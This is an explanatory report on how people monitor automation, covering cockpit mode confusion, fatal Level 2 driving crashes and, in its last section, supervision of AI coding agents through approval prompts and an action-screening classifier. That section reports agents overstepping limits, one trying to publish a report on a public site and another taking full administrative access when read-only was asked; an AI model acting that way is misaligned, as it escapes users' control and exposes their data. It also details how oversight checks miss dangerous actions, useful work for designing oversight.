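In the invented autothrottle, dormant idle needs its own label because it is the only state in which the pilot has to prevent a low speed. The other two states can share a label because the autothrottle prevents a low speed in both, and pressing the same button in either one leads to states that can also share a label. The motor can switch off only in guarded idle, and the display shows when it does. The display therefore needs only two labels, such as SPEED PROTECTED and SPEED NOT PROTECTED, one fewer than the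 repaired design has.

Whether two labels are enough depends on what the designer requires. If pilots also need to predict how steeply the aircraft will descend, they have to know whether the engines are being kept at idle, so the display needs the third label again. Pilots might also want to know whether protection could soon end, which is possible in guarded idle but not in speed. The two-label display does not show this difference.

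Heymann and Degani treat the machine model and the task requirements as given, so if a designer forgets a requirement, the procedure will remove the information the operator needs to meet it.

### When the mode is correct but the need for action is unclear

Suppose the invented autothrottle is dormant and the repaired display correctly shows NO SPD. The pilot must now decide whether to add thrust immediately.

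| Height | Speed | Label | Action needed now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 feet | 30 knots above target and falling | NO SPD | None, because the aircraft is slowing as planned |
| 500 feet | At target and falling | NO SPD | Add thrust |
| 10 feet | At target and falling | NO SPD | None, because the aircraft is landing |

The label is right in every row but does not settle what to do. To include this in the check, the designer has to expand each state x to cover the height and speed as well as the mode. If D(x) is what the operator can see in that state and A(x) is the action it needs, the display determines the action only if

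D(x₁) = D(x₂) implies A(x₁) = A(x₂)

for every two states x₁ and x₂ that can occur. The label alone fails, because D is the same in all three rows and A is not.

The pilot also has an altimeter and an airspeed indicator, which together with the label separate the three rows. So whether the cockpit passes depends on what the designer counts as the display. Counting all three instruments assumes that the pilot will read and combine them in time. A designer who doubts this can combine them into one signal, like the one that would have come on at 500 feet on Asiana 214, and silence it just before touchdown.

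Some context, such as a controller's plan to shorten the route, does not appear on any instrument. If the need for action depends on that context, a design that only rearranges existing data will fail the check. The designer must then add new data or accept that the operator has to supply the missing information.

### What these analyses have found

Most analyses of cockpit automation have looked for mode confusion rather than for the need to act. Rushby (2002), in *Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises*, also compares a model of the machine with a model of what the operator believes. He uses *model checking*, in which a computer searches every combination of states the models can reach. If the two models diverge, the designer gets the sequence of events that led there and can change the design, training or procedures.

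*Model Checking Interactor Specifications* (2001) applies model checking to a problem that Palmer reported in 1995 from realistic simulated flights. An automatic mode change led a pilot to do something that cancelled the automatic climb to an assigned altitude.

Vertical speed mode shows how that can happen. As Rushby explains, the pilot can change the rate of climb with a thumbwheel, and the altitude the pilot has set still limits the climb. Close to that altitude, the automation switches to capture mode. If turning the thumbwheel in capture mode removes the limit, the pilot's model is no longer correct, and an adjustment that was harmless a few seconds earlier will send the aircraft through its assigned altitude.

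Miller and Potts (1999) used a different approach in *Detecting Mode Confusion Through Formal Modeling and Analysis*. They worked at Rockwell Collins, which makes cockpit electronics, and analysed the mode logic of a *flight guidance system*, which calculates pitch and roll commands for the autopilot. The logic was a simplified example that the company's engineers had based on several real systems, and it was not used in a product in service.

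Miller and Potts searched for design features that had caused confusion before, rather than modeling the operator. One such feature is a pilot input that the automation ignores. To find these inputs, they used a theorem prover, a program that helps construct and check mathematical proofs. They tried to prove that every pilot input changes a mode, although they expected this to be false. Each place where the proof got stuck pointed to an exception, and they found seven. They then proved that the list was complete, which took the program a little over a minute. Engineers could repeat the proof whenever they changed the design.

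Not all seven are problems. In pitch mode, for example, turning the vertical speed wheel changes the target angle of the aircraft's nose, and this counts as an ignored input only because the mode stays the same.

The same technique found three mode changes that happen without a pilot's input. One was an internal step that pilots could hardly detect, and Miller and Potts thought it probably should not count as a mode change.

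Connecting a working model of the logic to a mock-up of the cockpit revealed other oddities. "Armed" meant different things in two closely related modes. Once armed, the sideways part of the approach mode was already steering the aircraft, while the vertical part waited and left another mode in control. Several inspections of the written specification had missed this.

On the mock-up's main display, an armed navigation mode and an armed approach mode looked the same. Only the lights around two buttons on a separate panel distinguished them. This design would pass Heymann and Degani's check because the lights provide the information, but a person sitting at the mock-up could see that the lights would be easy to overlook.

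Miller and Potts stress that pilots, designers and human factors experts have to judge each finding, because an apparent oddity may have a good reason. For example, one button normally switches off both the guidance and the mode labels, but when the autopilot is on, it removes only the guidance, as regulations require the labels to stay visible.

On the Boeing 737 MAX, two states that looked alike to pilots had fatal results. In *Analyses of the Boeing 737MAX Accidents*, Barshi, Degani and colleagues modelled the electric trim, which tilts the horizontal stabiliser on the tail to raise or lower the nose. Pulling back on the control column stops the trim if the autopilot is lowering the nose, but not if the automatic system MCAS is doing so, because the switch that responds to the column is disabled while MCAS is active. A pilot who doesn't know which system is moving the trim therefore can't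 predict what pulling back will do, and the crew of Lion Air 610 did not know that MCAS existed.

Barshi and colleagues suggest making the difference visible through a clear mode label, an alert or training. A response that works in either state would also help, at least in principle, because the pilot would not have to tell the states apart. The Lion Air captain used the trim switches on the control column to counter 21 successive MCAS activations. But he did not mention his trimming before asking the first officer to take over, and the first officer did not trim enough to keep the aircraft from diving.

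Barshi and colleagues did their analysis after the accidents, when they knew which part of the aircraft to model. They argue that designers could use the same method earlier, but their study does not show how many other oddities designers would have had to sort through to find this one.

There is some evidence that such models capture what pilots find difficult. Vakil and Hansman (2000), in *Analysis of Complexity Evolution Management and Human Performance Issues in Commercial Aircraft*, asked pilots which mode changes they found complex. They drew each change as a diagram and counted the independent paths through it, a measure that programmers use for software. The mode changes that pilots had named scored high. This supports using the measure to decide what to examine first, although pilots do not necessarily make mistakes with the mode changes they call complex.

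### The size and accuracy of the models

The number of states grows quickly as designers add detail. The four main automatic functions described by Sherry and Donnelly can be on or off in 16 combinations. Adding ten other conditions, each true or false, and dividing height and speed into 20 bands each gives

16 × 2¹⁰ × 20 × 20 ≈ 6.6 million states.

Each additional true-or-false condition doubles this number. With an operator model of 50 states, there could be up to 328 million pairs. Many of them can never occur, and computers can search very large models, but designers usually still have to simplify.

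Simplifying a model can remove the part that most needs checking. The example that Miller and Potts analysed left out the more complex vertical navigation modes, which they identify as a main source of mode confusion. It also covered when modes change but not how each mode flies the aircraft. They point out that this second omission matters for some accidents, such as the 1994 crash of an Airbus A330 on a test flight at Toulouse. The aircraft unexpectedly entered an altitude acquisition mode, the only mode without protection against extreme pitch. A model of the mode changes alone would not include that lack of protection.

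Coarse bands cause a similar problem. If a model treats all heights below 1,000 feet as one band, it cannot distinguish an aircraft that needs thrust at 500 feet from one that is landing. *Example of a Complementary Use of Model Checking and Agent-Based Simulation* (Gelman, Feigh and Rushby, 2013) combines model checking with a simulation of pilots and automation over time. Model checking covers every sequence within a simpler model. Simulation can follow continuous changes in speed and height, but only in the flights that someone runs.

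The designer also has to decide which events outside the automation to include in the model. If the model leaves out controllers assigning an altitude below a climbing aircraft, the search will not find the missed altitude that puzzled pilots in the questionnaire study. If the model leaves out radio altimeter errors, the search will not find the false landing on Turkish Airlines 1951.

The choice of operator model matters just as much. The Asiana 214 cockpit would pass a check that used a complete and correct model, because a pilot with that model could have worked out from the display that nothing was controlling the speed, but it would fail a check that used what the pilot flying believed. Rushby suggests taking operator models from training materials or from human factors experts. A designer could also run the check with common misconceptions, such as the belief that every vertical navigation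 mode takes its target altitude from the flight plan.

A pilot's correct mental model of a system may not last through an emergency. Barshi and colleagues note that fatigue and stress can degrade what a pilot knows. On Lion Air 610, the captain's control column shook continuously, and the first officer had trouble finding a checklist. An ordinary operator model assumes that the operator remembers every rule and notices every signal.

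A display can pass this kind of check even when the only difference between two states is a small label that pilots rarely look at. *A formal method for including the probability of erroneous human task behavior* (Bolton, Zheng and Kang) adds the likelihood of human error to the analysis. Earlier versions could show only whether an error could ever cause a problem. The result still depends on realistic error rates for the display, which for a new design have to come from trials with people.

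## Driving systems that need the driver while working normally

Drivers who use driving automation have much the same task as airline pilots, but few have trained for it, and on a motorway they may have only seconds to act. How much they have to notice themselves depends on which tasks the car handles and which it leaves to them.

### Levels of driving automation

SAE International, an engineering standards body, defines six levels of driving automation in its standard J3016. US crash investigators were still using the April 2021 edition in 2026.

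| Level | What the automation does | What the driver does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | At most warns or briefly brakes in an emergency | Drives |
| 1 | Steers or controls speed | Does the rest of the driving |
| 2 | Steers and controls speed | Watches the road and the automation, and intervenes whenever necessary |
| 3 | Does all the driving under certain conditions | Takes over when the system requests it |
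| 4 | Does all the driving under certain conditions and stops safely if it cannot continue | Nothing while the system is on |
| 5 | Does all the driving wherever a person could drive | Nothing while the system is on |

The most important boundary for monitoring is between Levels 2 and 3. A Level 2 car may hold its lane and speed perfectly while it heads for a stopped lorry. The driver has to notice, possibly without a warning, that this normal behaviour no longer suits the road. At Level 3, the system has to detect when it is reaching its limits and request a takeover. The driver can stop watching the road but has to stay ready to respond to a request or to an obvious breakdown, such as a burst tyre.

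The levels describe how responsibility is divided between the driver and the system, but a system can still perform its part badly. If a Level 3 system fails to recognise that it has reached a limit, it issues no request to take over, and the driver may not be watching the road.

Each system also has an *operational design domain*, the set of conditions its manufacturer built it for, such as types of road, speeds and weather. NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) describes such limits for Ford's BlueCruise, a Level 2 system. Its hands-free mode works only on certain mapped motorways, at up to 80 mph, where the lanes are wide enough and have visible markings on both sides. A second mode, which requires drivers to keep their hands on the wheel, works on any type of road.

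A car can be within all these limits and still meet something it cannot handle, because the limits mostly describe the road. For example, a broken-down car can block a lane on a well-marked, fully mapped motorway.

### A stopped car in Philadelphia

At 3:16 a.m. on 3 March 2024, a Ford Mustang Mach-E was travelling in hands-free mode at about 72 mph in the left lane of Interstate 95 in Philadelphia. A Toyota Prius had broken down in that lane, and the driver of a Hyundai Elantra had stopped behind it to help. The Ford hit the Elantra without braking or swerving. The crash killed the drivers of the two stopped cars, who were outside or getting out.

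The crash happened in a roadworks zone with a 45 mph speed limit. BlueCruise does not switch off for roadworks alone, and this stretch met its conditions for hands-free driving.

**What the system detected.** The Ford recorded what its radar and camera together detected in its path during the last two seconds.

| Seconds before impact | Vehicle detected |
|---|---|
| 2.0 and 1.8 | A moving vehicle 233 feet ahead, about 15 feet to the right |
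| 1.6 to 0.6 | None |
| 0.4 | A stationary vehicle 49 feet ahead, with a confidence of 0 on a scale of 0 to 5 |
| 0.2 to 0 | The same vehicle, still with a confidence of 0; the system requests a collision warning just before impact |

The moving vehicle was probably a Hyundai Genesis whose driver had just swerved around the stopped cars. The stationary one was the Elantra. Even if the Ford had braked hard as soon as the system detected the Elantra, it would still have hit the car at about 65 mph.

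Ford's BlueCruise controls speed through *adaptive cruise control*, which holds a set speed and slows down behind slower vehicles. Ford designed it not to slow for stationary vehicles, meaning those the sensors have never registered as moving, when the car is traveling above 65 mph. At long range the sensors can mistake a sign or a bridge for a stopped car, and Ford wanted to avoid the sudden, unnecessary braking this would cause. Cars pass far more signs and bridges than stopped vehicles, so even a small error rate would make most braking for apparently stationary vehicles unnecessary.

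Automatic emergency braking, a separate function, was switched on. It needed a confidence of 5 to act, and Ford told the NTSB that it would not expect current systems to reach that confidence when approaching a stationary car at high speed in the dark. The owner's manual warned that cruise control was not a collision avoidance system, but did not mention the 65 mph rule.

The road curved and rose slightly, and the NTSB calculated that the driver could have seen the Elantra from at least 524 feet away. A car would cover that distance in about 5 seconds at 71 mph, or 7.9 seconds at the speed limit.

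Part of that time goes on braking. Suppose the car can slow by 22.5 feet per second every second, which is hard braking on a dry road. At 71 mph, or 104 feet per second, it needs

104² / (2 × 22.5) ≈ 240 feet

to stop. The driver then has to start braking within

(524 − 240) / 104 ≈ 2.7 seconds

of the Elantra coming into view. At 45 mph the car needs only 97 feet, and the driver has 6.5 seconds.

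The real driver may have had less time, because the Genesis could have hidden the Elantra until the Genesis swerved. The NTSB could not establish when it swerved, but still concluded that an attentive driver at the speed limit would probably have had time to see the hazard and at least begin to avoid it.

A camera image from two seconds before the crash shows the driver holding what looks like a phone, and the NTSB estimated her blood alcohol at roughly twice the legal standard for presuming impairment. It attributed the crash to impairment, distraction and overreliance on the automation. Her speed contributed, as did Ford's failure to connect BlueCruise properly to its speed-limiting system. The crash is therefore poor evidence of how sober drivers monitor a Level 2 car, but the automation would have handled the Elantra the same way whoever was driving.

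Ford responded that the investigation had found "no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise", according to a CNN story carried by KTVZ. This fits the sensor record, but researchers disagree about what counts as an automation failure, and some would include a case like this one.

*Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* (2025) describes a similar crash from December 2022, on a straight, well-lit urban expressway. A Level 2 car braked and steered only as it approached a construction zone, where it hit an engineering vehicle. It had given no warning or takeover request.

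Other drivers do intervene in time. In an interview study, *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements*, one driver described stopping at a railway crossing while a train went through. The car's screen showed the train as a line of lorries. When the lorries disappeared, the car began to accelerate, and the driver braked. The driver could see the train, so it was obvious that the car should not be moving.

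### Displaying the limits of cruise control

Drivers find it harder to intervene when the automation is doing roughly the right thing but not enough of it. Suppose a car is travelling at 25 metres per second, or 90 km/h, 37.5 metres behind another. Its cruise control can brake at up to 2.75 metres per second squared. If the car in front suddenly slows to 15 metres per second, the braking needed to avoid touching it is

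(25 − 15)² / (2 × 37.5) ≈ 1.3 metres per second squared,

which the cruise control can manage. If the car in front slows to 10 metres per second, the figure is 3.0, which is more than it can manage. The driver feels the car start to brake in both cases, but has to intervene in only one of them.

Seppelt and Lee (2006), in *Making adaptive cruise control (ACC) limits visibile*, tested a display that shows how close the cruise control is to this limit. A yellow shape on a dashboard screen changes continuously with three quantities:

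- Its vertical position shows the *time headway*, the distance to the vehicle in front divided by the driver's own speed. The shape sinks as the gap closes.
- Its height shows the *time to collision*, the distance divided by the difference in speed. The shape grows taller as a collision gets closer.
- Its width shows the difference in speed.

The shape is a triangle, like a give-way sign, when the car is catching up with the vehicle in front or matching its speed, and a trapezoid when that vehicle is pulling away. Fixed dashed lines mark the limits of the cruise control's braking, so a driver can see the shape approach these lines before it crosses them.

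In a driving simulator, 24 people aged 25 to 40 each made four 20-minute drives, two by hand and two with cruise control available. Some had the display and others did not. In heavy traffic, the vehicle in front sometimes braked harder than the cruise control could. In rain, the radar sometimes lost the vehicle in front for up to about five seconds, and the car sped up. Each drive with cruise control available could include up to 44 such events, which occurred only while the cruise control was on.

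The display helped drivers in traffic. Drivers who had it braked more often when the cruise control reached its limit, and they braked just as quickly in severe events as in mild ones. Drivers without it took longer to respond as the events became more severe. There were five collisions without the display and none with it. Drivers with the display also switched off the cruise control more often before the hardest braking began.

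The display did not significantly improve braking in rain. Drivers mostly switched the cruise control off in heavy rain, so there were only 46 brake responses to compare. The signal was also weaker, because the shape faded as the rain got heavier and froze when the radar lost the vehicle in front. Seppelt and Lee think the fading made the freezing harder to notice.

The display did not seem to overload drivers. They also had to answer spoken questions about restaurants, and in rain those with the display took an average of 2.9 seconds to answer, compared with 4.1 seconds for those without it.

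The result in traffic is encouraging, but it rests on few crashes and would mean less if one or two drivers had several of the five collisions. The display made no significant difference to the overall share of interventions that were safe. Having up to 44 events in 20 minutes probably kept drivers alert. Seppelt and Lee argue that this could make the display look less useful than it would be on real roads, where drivers who rarely meet a limit of the automation come to rely on it more. But those drivers may also stop looking at the display.

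It also depends on the sensors. In the Philadelphia crash, the Ford's data showed no vehicle between 1.6 and 0.6 seconds before impact, so a shape based on that data could not have shown one either.

### Attentive drivers who still crashed

A driver can look straight at a hazard and still not intervene. Victor, Tivesten and colleagues studied this on a test track with 106 Volvo employees who did not work on driving automation (*Automation Expectation Mismatch*, 2018).

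Each participant spent about 30 minutes in a car that steered itself and followed another car at 70 km/h with almost no errors. Then the car in front swerved around an object in the lane, either an inflatable car or a full rubbish bag. Participants could see the object in a bend 14 seconds before they reached it, but the car in front then hid it until about 3 seconds before impact.

The researchers ran three experiments and prepared the drivers more in each one than in the last. In the third experiment, half the drivers also had to keep their hands on the wheel.

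| Experiment | Drivers | Preparation | Reminders during the drive | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | Short instruction to supervise the car | None | The car braked by itself; one driver steered before it did |
| 2 | 16 | Two-page manual stressing the driver's responsibility | To watch the road | 5 hit the bag |
| 3, hands free | 30 | Half an hour of training on the car's limits | To watch the road | 7 hit the bag or the inflatable car |
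| 3, hands on wheel | 30 | The same training | To watch the road and hold the wheel | 9 hit the bag or the inflatable car |

In the second and third experiments, where the car did not brake for the object, 21 of 76 drivers (28 percent) crashed. The differences between the groups were not statistically significant, so the results do not show that holding the wheel made things worse, but they also give no sign that it helped.

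The reminders did help keep drivers' eyes on the road. In the first experiment, 11 of the 30 drivers looked away or closed their eyes for more than 8 seconds at some point, and one was asleep when the car reached the object. Nobody in the second experiment looked away for that long, and all five drivers who crashed in it had their eyes on the road throughout the last 5 seconds.

Drivers who watched the road crashed much less often than those who looked away, but some still hit the object. The percentages reported for the third experiment imply that six of the nine drivers who glanced away during the last 5 seconds crashed, as did ten of the 51 who kept their eyes on the road.

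The drivers' explanations suggest why. To intervene, they had to see the object, conclude that the car would not avoid it, and act in time. Many had trouble with the second step. Of the 16 who crashed in the third experiment, 11 realised too late that they had to act. One recalled thinking "no it might handle this". Across the last two experiments, drivers who crashed rated their trust in the car to handle the situation at 6.2 out of 7, while those who avoided the object rated it at 3.8.

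The drivers had been told in training that the car did not detect objects on the road, so their mental model could have been correct. But half an hour of smooth driving seems to have led them to form a situation model in which the car would brake. Several said they trusted the car because it had kept its lane and distance so well, but neither ability shows that it can detect a rubbish bag.

Waiting to see whether the car will brake can also leave the driver too little time to stop. At 70 km/h (19.4 metres per second), a car braking at 7 metres per second squared needs 27 metres to stop, so it must start braking at least 1.4 seconds before impact. In the first experiment, the automatic braking began 2 seconds before impact. A driver who expects the car to brake at that point, sees that it does not, and takes one second to respond has only one second left, which is too late to stop, so the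 driver can only steer.

The test track limits what the study can show about real roads. Researchers sat in the car, there was no other traffic, and an inflatable car or a rubbish bag may not have seemed worth avoiding. Some drivers who crashed said they had expected a controlled test to be safe. Nobody drove the same route by hand, so the study cannot show how many people would have hit the object without automation.

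A simulator study, *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, did make that comparison. Drivers responded to developing hazards significantly later, and with less time left before a collision, in a hands-off Level 2 car than when driving by hand. The level of automation significantly affected when they first looked at the hazard in only one case, which the researchers suspect was due to chance. This fits the test-track result, since drivers seemed to look at hazards about as early with the automation on but wait longer before acting.

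### Monitoring the driver's gaze

Many Level 2 cars use a camera to check whether the driver is watching the road. BlueCruise gives an alert when the driver has looked away continuously for 5 seconds. The system restarts its timer whenever it detects a glance at the road, even one lasting 0.2 seconds.

A second BlueCruise crash shows how much inattention this rule permits. On 24 February 2024, a Mach-E in hands-free mode hit a stationary Honda in the centre lane of Interstate 10 in San Antonio at 74.7 mph, killing the Honda's driver. The road was straight and lit, and the NTSB calculated that the Honda had been in clear view for about 12 seconds. The Mach-E's driver was following directions on the car's central screen to a charging station.

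The system had prompted the driver twice to look at the road, 29 seconds and 8 seconds before the crash. In the last 5 seconds, he looked mostly at the screen, for 1 to 1.6 seconds at a time. His short glances at the road in between added up to about a second at most, and the last one lasted 0.2 seconds. The system classified him as attentive throughout.

Under this rule, a driver could look away for 4.8 seconds, glance at the road for 0.2 seconds, and repeat this for an hour without an alert, watching the road 4 percent of the time. At 74.7 mph, the car travels about 525 feet each time the driver looks away.

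In Philadelphia, the system recorded the driver's gaze as on the road for the last 5 seconds and classified her as attentive with high confidence, but she was probably looking at a phone held between her eyes and the road.

The NTSB recommended that Ford's system add up short glances over a longer period and distinguish the road from objects held in front of it. Adding up glances is feasible, since the reminders on the Volvo test track responded when a driver had looked mostly away for 12 or 17 seconds. Drivers on that track still crashed even though the reminders worked. Better gaze monitoring would address what went wrong in San Antonio, but it cannot detect that a driver is watching a hazard and expecting the car to brake.

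### Alerts triggered by the road ahead

Another approach is to tell drivers what is coming and what the car will do about it. Pradhan, Crossman and Sypniewski, in *Improving Driver Engagement During L2 Automation*, compared this with alerts based only on gaze.

The context system projected a display in front of the driver that described each upcoming situation and how the automation would behave. If the driver had not looked at the road for 3 seconds in a row during the last 30, or had to take over, the system added a chime, a spoken description and a seat vibration. Between these situations, it gave distracted drivers messages specific to the road ahead, such as "Highway entrance ramp ahead; please scan for traffic". The comparison system flashed a yellow light after 7 seconds of inattention and gave stronger warnings after 12 and 17 seconds, without giving any information about the road.

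Seven people drove a simulator for 15 minutes with each system while doing tasks on a tablet, such as watching short videos. An experimenter watched them and triggered the alerts by hand.

| Measure | Context alerts | Gaze-only alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent looking at the road in the seconds before a takeover | 77% | 58% |
| Time spent looking away while the automation was on | 60% | 52% |
| Drivers' rating of how aware they were of situations beforehand | 6.5 | 4.8 |

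With context alerts, drivers watched the road less while the automation was on than they did with gaze-only alerts, but more in the seconds before a takeover. While driving by hand, they looked away 27 percent of the time with context alerts and 40 percent with gaze-only alerts. This divides attention efficiently if the system announces every situation that matters, but if it misses one, the driver is more likely to be looking at the tablet.

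The two systems also had different rules for when a driver counted as inattentive, which may be another reason drivers looked away more during automation. The statistical tests pooled many answers and eye movements from the same seven people, which makes the results look more certain than they are. Pradhan and colleagues call the study a pilot. It did not measure whether drivers intervened sooner or avoided more collisions.

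Context alerts also depend on accurate, current information. Maps show entrance ramps but not a car that broke down five minutes ago. The map in the Philadelphia Ford still listed the speed limit as 55 mph, although roadside signs showed 45. Drivers may also come to ignore a warning they hear at every entrance ramp, because most ramps need no intervention.

The comparison below includes Seppelt and Lee's display. The entries are inferences from how each design works, since nobody has tested all three together.

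| Situation | Gaze alert | Road-context alert | Display of cruise control's limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic is about to join from a ramp, and the driver is looking at the central screen | Comes once the driver has looked away for long enough | Comes before the ramp | Changes only once a joining car is in front |
| A car has stopped in the lane, and the driver is looking at a phone held above the wheel | May not come, because the gaze seems to be on the road | Comes only if the system has a report of the stopped car | Changes only if the sensors detect the car |
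| The driver sees an obstacle and expects the car to brake | Does not come | Helps if it states that the car will not brake | Helps if the sensors detect the obstacle |

A message about what the car will not do most directly addresses the problem on the test track. Those drivers had already been told about the limits during half an hour of training, but a message at the right moment might be harder to discount. In Philadelphia, for instance, the car could have warned the driver on entering the roadworks that it would not brake for stopped vehicles at its current speed. It would not have needed to detect the Elantra to give that warning.

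### What current rules require

As of March 2026, the United States had no federal performance requirements for driver monitoring in Level 2 cars, and did not require manufacturers to record what the automation was doing before a crash. The NTSB, which cannot make rules, recommended both. The European New Car Assessment Programme and the US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which rate cars, already test driver monitoring more strictly. The European programme's October 2025 protocol also includes tests in which a vehicle moves aside to reveal another 2 or 3 seconds before a collision, much like the Volvo experiments.

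Manufacturers must report serious crashes involving Level 2 systems to the US road safety regulator. Since June 2025, the deadline has been five days after the manufacturer learns of the crash, which can be long after it happens. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later, from the driver's post on an internet forum, and of the Philadelphia crash a month later, from investigators. Ford reported 35 crashes between July 2021 and December 2025, but the NTSB considers the national data probably incomplete. The data also leave out every occasion on which a driver intervened in time, so nobody can tell from them how often Level 2 cars need their drivers.

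The NTSB also wants federal guidelines that limit each system's speed to what it can handle. Above 65 mph, Ford's cruise control stops responding to stationary vehicles, yet drivers can use it hands-free at up to 80. A limit of 65 would remove that gap, although the car would still have to detect a stopped vehicle in time to brake. Drivers would lose some convenience, but they would no longer have to remember a limitation that isn't in the owner's manual.

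## AI agents and the moments that need a person

People supervise AI agents much as drivers supervise a Level 2 car, except that the agent edits files, browses websites or sends messages. A language model chooses an action, such as running a command. A program carries it out, and the model uses the result to choose the next action. This loop repeats until the agent finishes or asks a question, or until the user stops it. The user can usually see a list of actions as the agent works, and the agent writes a report at the end.

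Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that Claude Code, the company's coding agent, typically worked for about 45 seconds before it stopped. By early January 2026, though, one stretch of work in a thousand lasted more than 45 minutes, and few users will read every action for that long.

### One command, several folders

Suppose a user asks an agent to free up space on a full disk. The agent finds a large folder called "output" that nobody has opened for months, and is about to delete it.

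| What the folder holds | What the user wants | Is deleting it right? |
|---|---|---|
| Files that a program can recreate in an hour | More disk space | Yes |
| The same files | More disk space, but also to show the files to a customer in ten minutes | Not yet |
| The only copy of last year's measurements | More disk space | No |
| The only copy of measurements that the user has promised to erase | To keep the promise | Yes |

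The command is the same in every row and works as designed. A prompt that shows only the command therefore fails the earlier check for displays, because situations that look the same need different actions. Listing the folder's contents and any backups would distinguish some of the rows, but it would not reveal the customer's visit or the promise, which only the user knows about.

Software teams meet the same problem when an agent *pushes* code, which means uploading it to a shared repository. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) notes that the same push can be routine if it goes to the team's private repository or a leak if it goes to a public one.

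### Four ways to bring in the user

| Method | What triggers it | What the user sees | How it can fail with the folder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of every action | Any command or file change | The deletion command, after many harmless ones | The user approves it out of habit |
| Approval of selected actions | A rule or a classifier that marks the action as risky | Only the marked actions | The rule treats the folder as disposable |
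| Question from the agent | Something in the task that the agent treats as unclear | A question, often with options | The agent treats the folder as rubbish and doesn't ask |
| Interruption by the user | Something the user notices | The list of actions, or the files themselves | The folder is gone before the user reads about it |

Products combine these methods. For example, an agent may ask before it sends a message, while the user can stop it at any time.

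### Approving every action

At first, Claude Code asked for approval before every file change and every command, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. Asking each time gives the user a chance to stop any deletion before it happens, but it also produces many prompts about harmless actions. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the result as "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

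Anthropic reports that users approve 97 percent of these prompts but reject 39 percent of the plans the agent proposes. The approval rate alone does not show carelessness, because most commands are safe and careful users would approve nearly all of them too. The contrast with plans is stronger evidence of carelessness, although people can reject a plan they see no danger in because they want something different. A plan is also easier to judge, since it describes what the agent will do in terms of the user's goal.

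In an experiment, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor, who knew only that it was a coding study. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The testers stopped 143 of these commands, or 13.6 percent. A *classifier*, a model that judges each action before it runs, stopped 937 of the same commands, or 89 percent.

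The classifier stopped 800 commands that the testers approved, and the testers stopped six that the classifier allowed. Together they would have stopped 943, so adding a person to review every command would have improved on the classifier by about half a percentage point. The share of dangerous commands that the testers stopped also fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts.

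The testers had nothing of their own to lose, so they were probably less careful than they would be with their own files. But the commands were obviously dangerous. Deleting "output" looks ordinary, and a tester who had never seen the folder could not have known that it held the only copy of anything. The experiment therefore shows how poorly people screen a long series of prompts for obvious danger, but not how well owners judge ordinary actions on their own files.

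Anthropic does not report how often the classifier blocked safe commands in this experiment, and a classifier that blocked everything would have stopped all 1,053. However, *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that the classifier wrongly blocked about 0.4 percent of actions in real use. Willison, a programmer who writes about AI tools, accepts that the classifier is better than constantly asking for approval but points out that 11 percent of the dangerous commands would still have run.

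### Approving selected actions

For some time, users have been choosing which actions an agent can take without their approval. By June 2026, about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets certain commands run without a permission prompt. Many of these rules allow any program written in a language such as Python, and such a program can do almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off.

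Since August 2026, Claude Code has used the classifier by default on most individual and team plans. It looks for actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. When it blocks one, the agent usually finds another way or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the system goes back to asking for approval. So a block does not always bring in a person, and the user often learns of it only from the list of actions.

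In one case inside Anthropic, an agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. In another, a user asked for read-only access to billing data, and the agent chose a role with full administrative control. The classifier stopped both actions. They would have completed the tasks but were wrong for reasons outside them, such as who could read the report.

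The classifier misses fewer attacks when it has more context. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested it with artificial attacks, and Anthropic then gave it more information about the environment, such as whether a code repository was public. On attacks that Anthropic had not seen, the improved version caught about half of those the original had missed, but missed about 2 percent of those the original had caught. Over all the attacks, the miss rate fell from 12 to 7 percent. These attacks were more malicious than an agent's ordinary mistakes, so neither rate applies to everyday use.

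Whether a prompt is worth showing depends on what a mistake would cost and on whether the user would catch it. If *p* is the chance that the action is wrong, *q* the chance that the user notices, *L* the time a mistake would cost and *c* the time a prompt takes, a prompt saves time on average when

p·q·L > c.

Suppose a prompt takes 30 seconds and losing the folder would cost ten hours, or 36,000 seconds. For a user who never misses a mistake, the prompt is worthwhile if at least one such deletion in 1,200 is wrong. For a user who notices 13.6 percent of mistakes, the figure is

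30 / (0.136 × 36,000) ≈ 0.006,

or about one in 163. If the folder has a backup that takes five minutes to restore, even the perfect user should see a prompt only when at least one deletion in ten is wrong. These numbers are invented apart from the 13.6 percent, and they leave out the effect of each prompt on the next. Every needless prompt lowers *q*, much as needless alarms teach pilots to ignore an alert.

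Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3 percent of the flagged sessions with manual approval and in 2.4 percent of those with the classifier. Nobody assigned users to a method, so the two groups may have been doing different work. A model graded the sessions, and the comparison leaves out those that the safety systems failed to flag.

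### Questions from the agent

An agent can also stop and ask. OpenAI says its GPT-6 Astra model asks questions when the answers could change the outcome. In Codex, the company's coding agent, the model carries on with work that doesn't depend on the reply. If no reply comes, it makes sensible assumptions where it can but waits on decisions with serious consequences.

Anthropic had its model sort the reasons for 500,000 stops by the agent and 500,000 interruptions by users. The most common reasons were these.

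| Why Claude Code stopped | Share | Why users interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | To supply missing technical context or a correction | 32% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | The agent was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
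| To get missing passwords or access | 12% | They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

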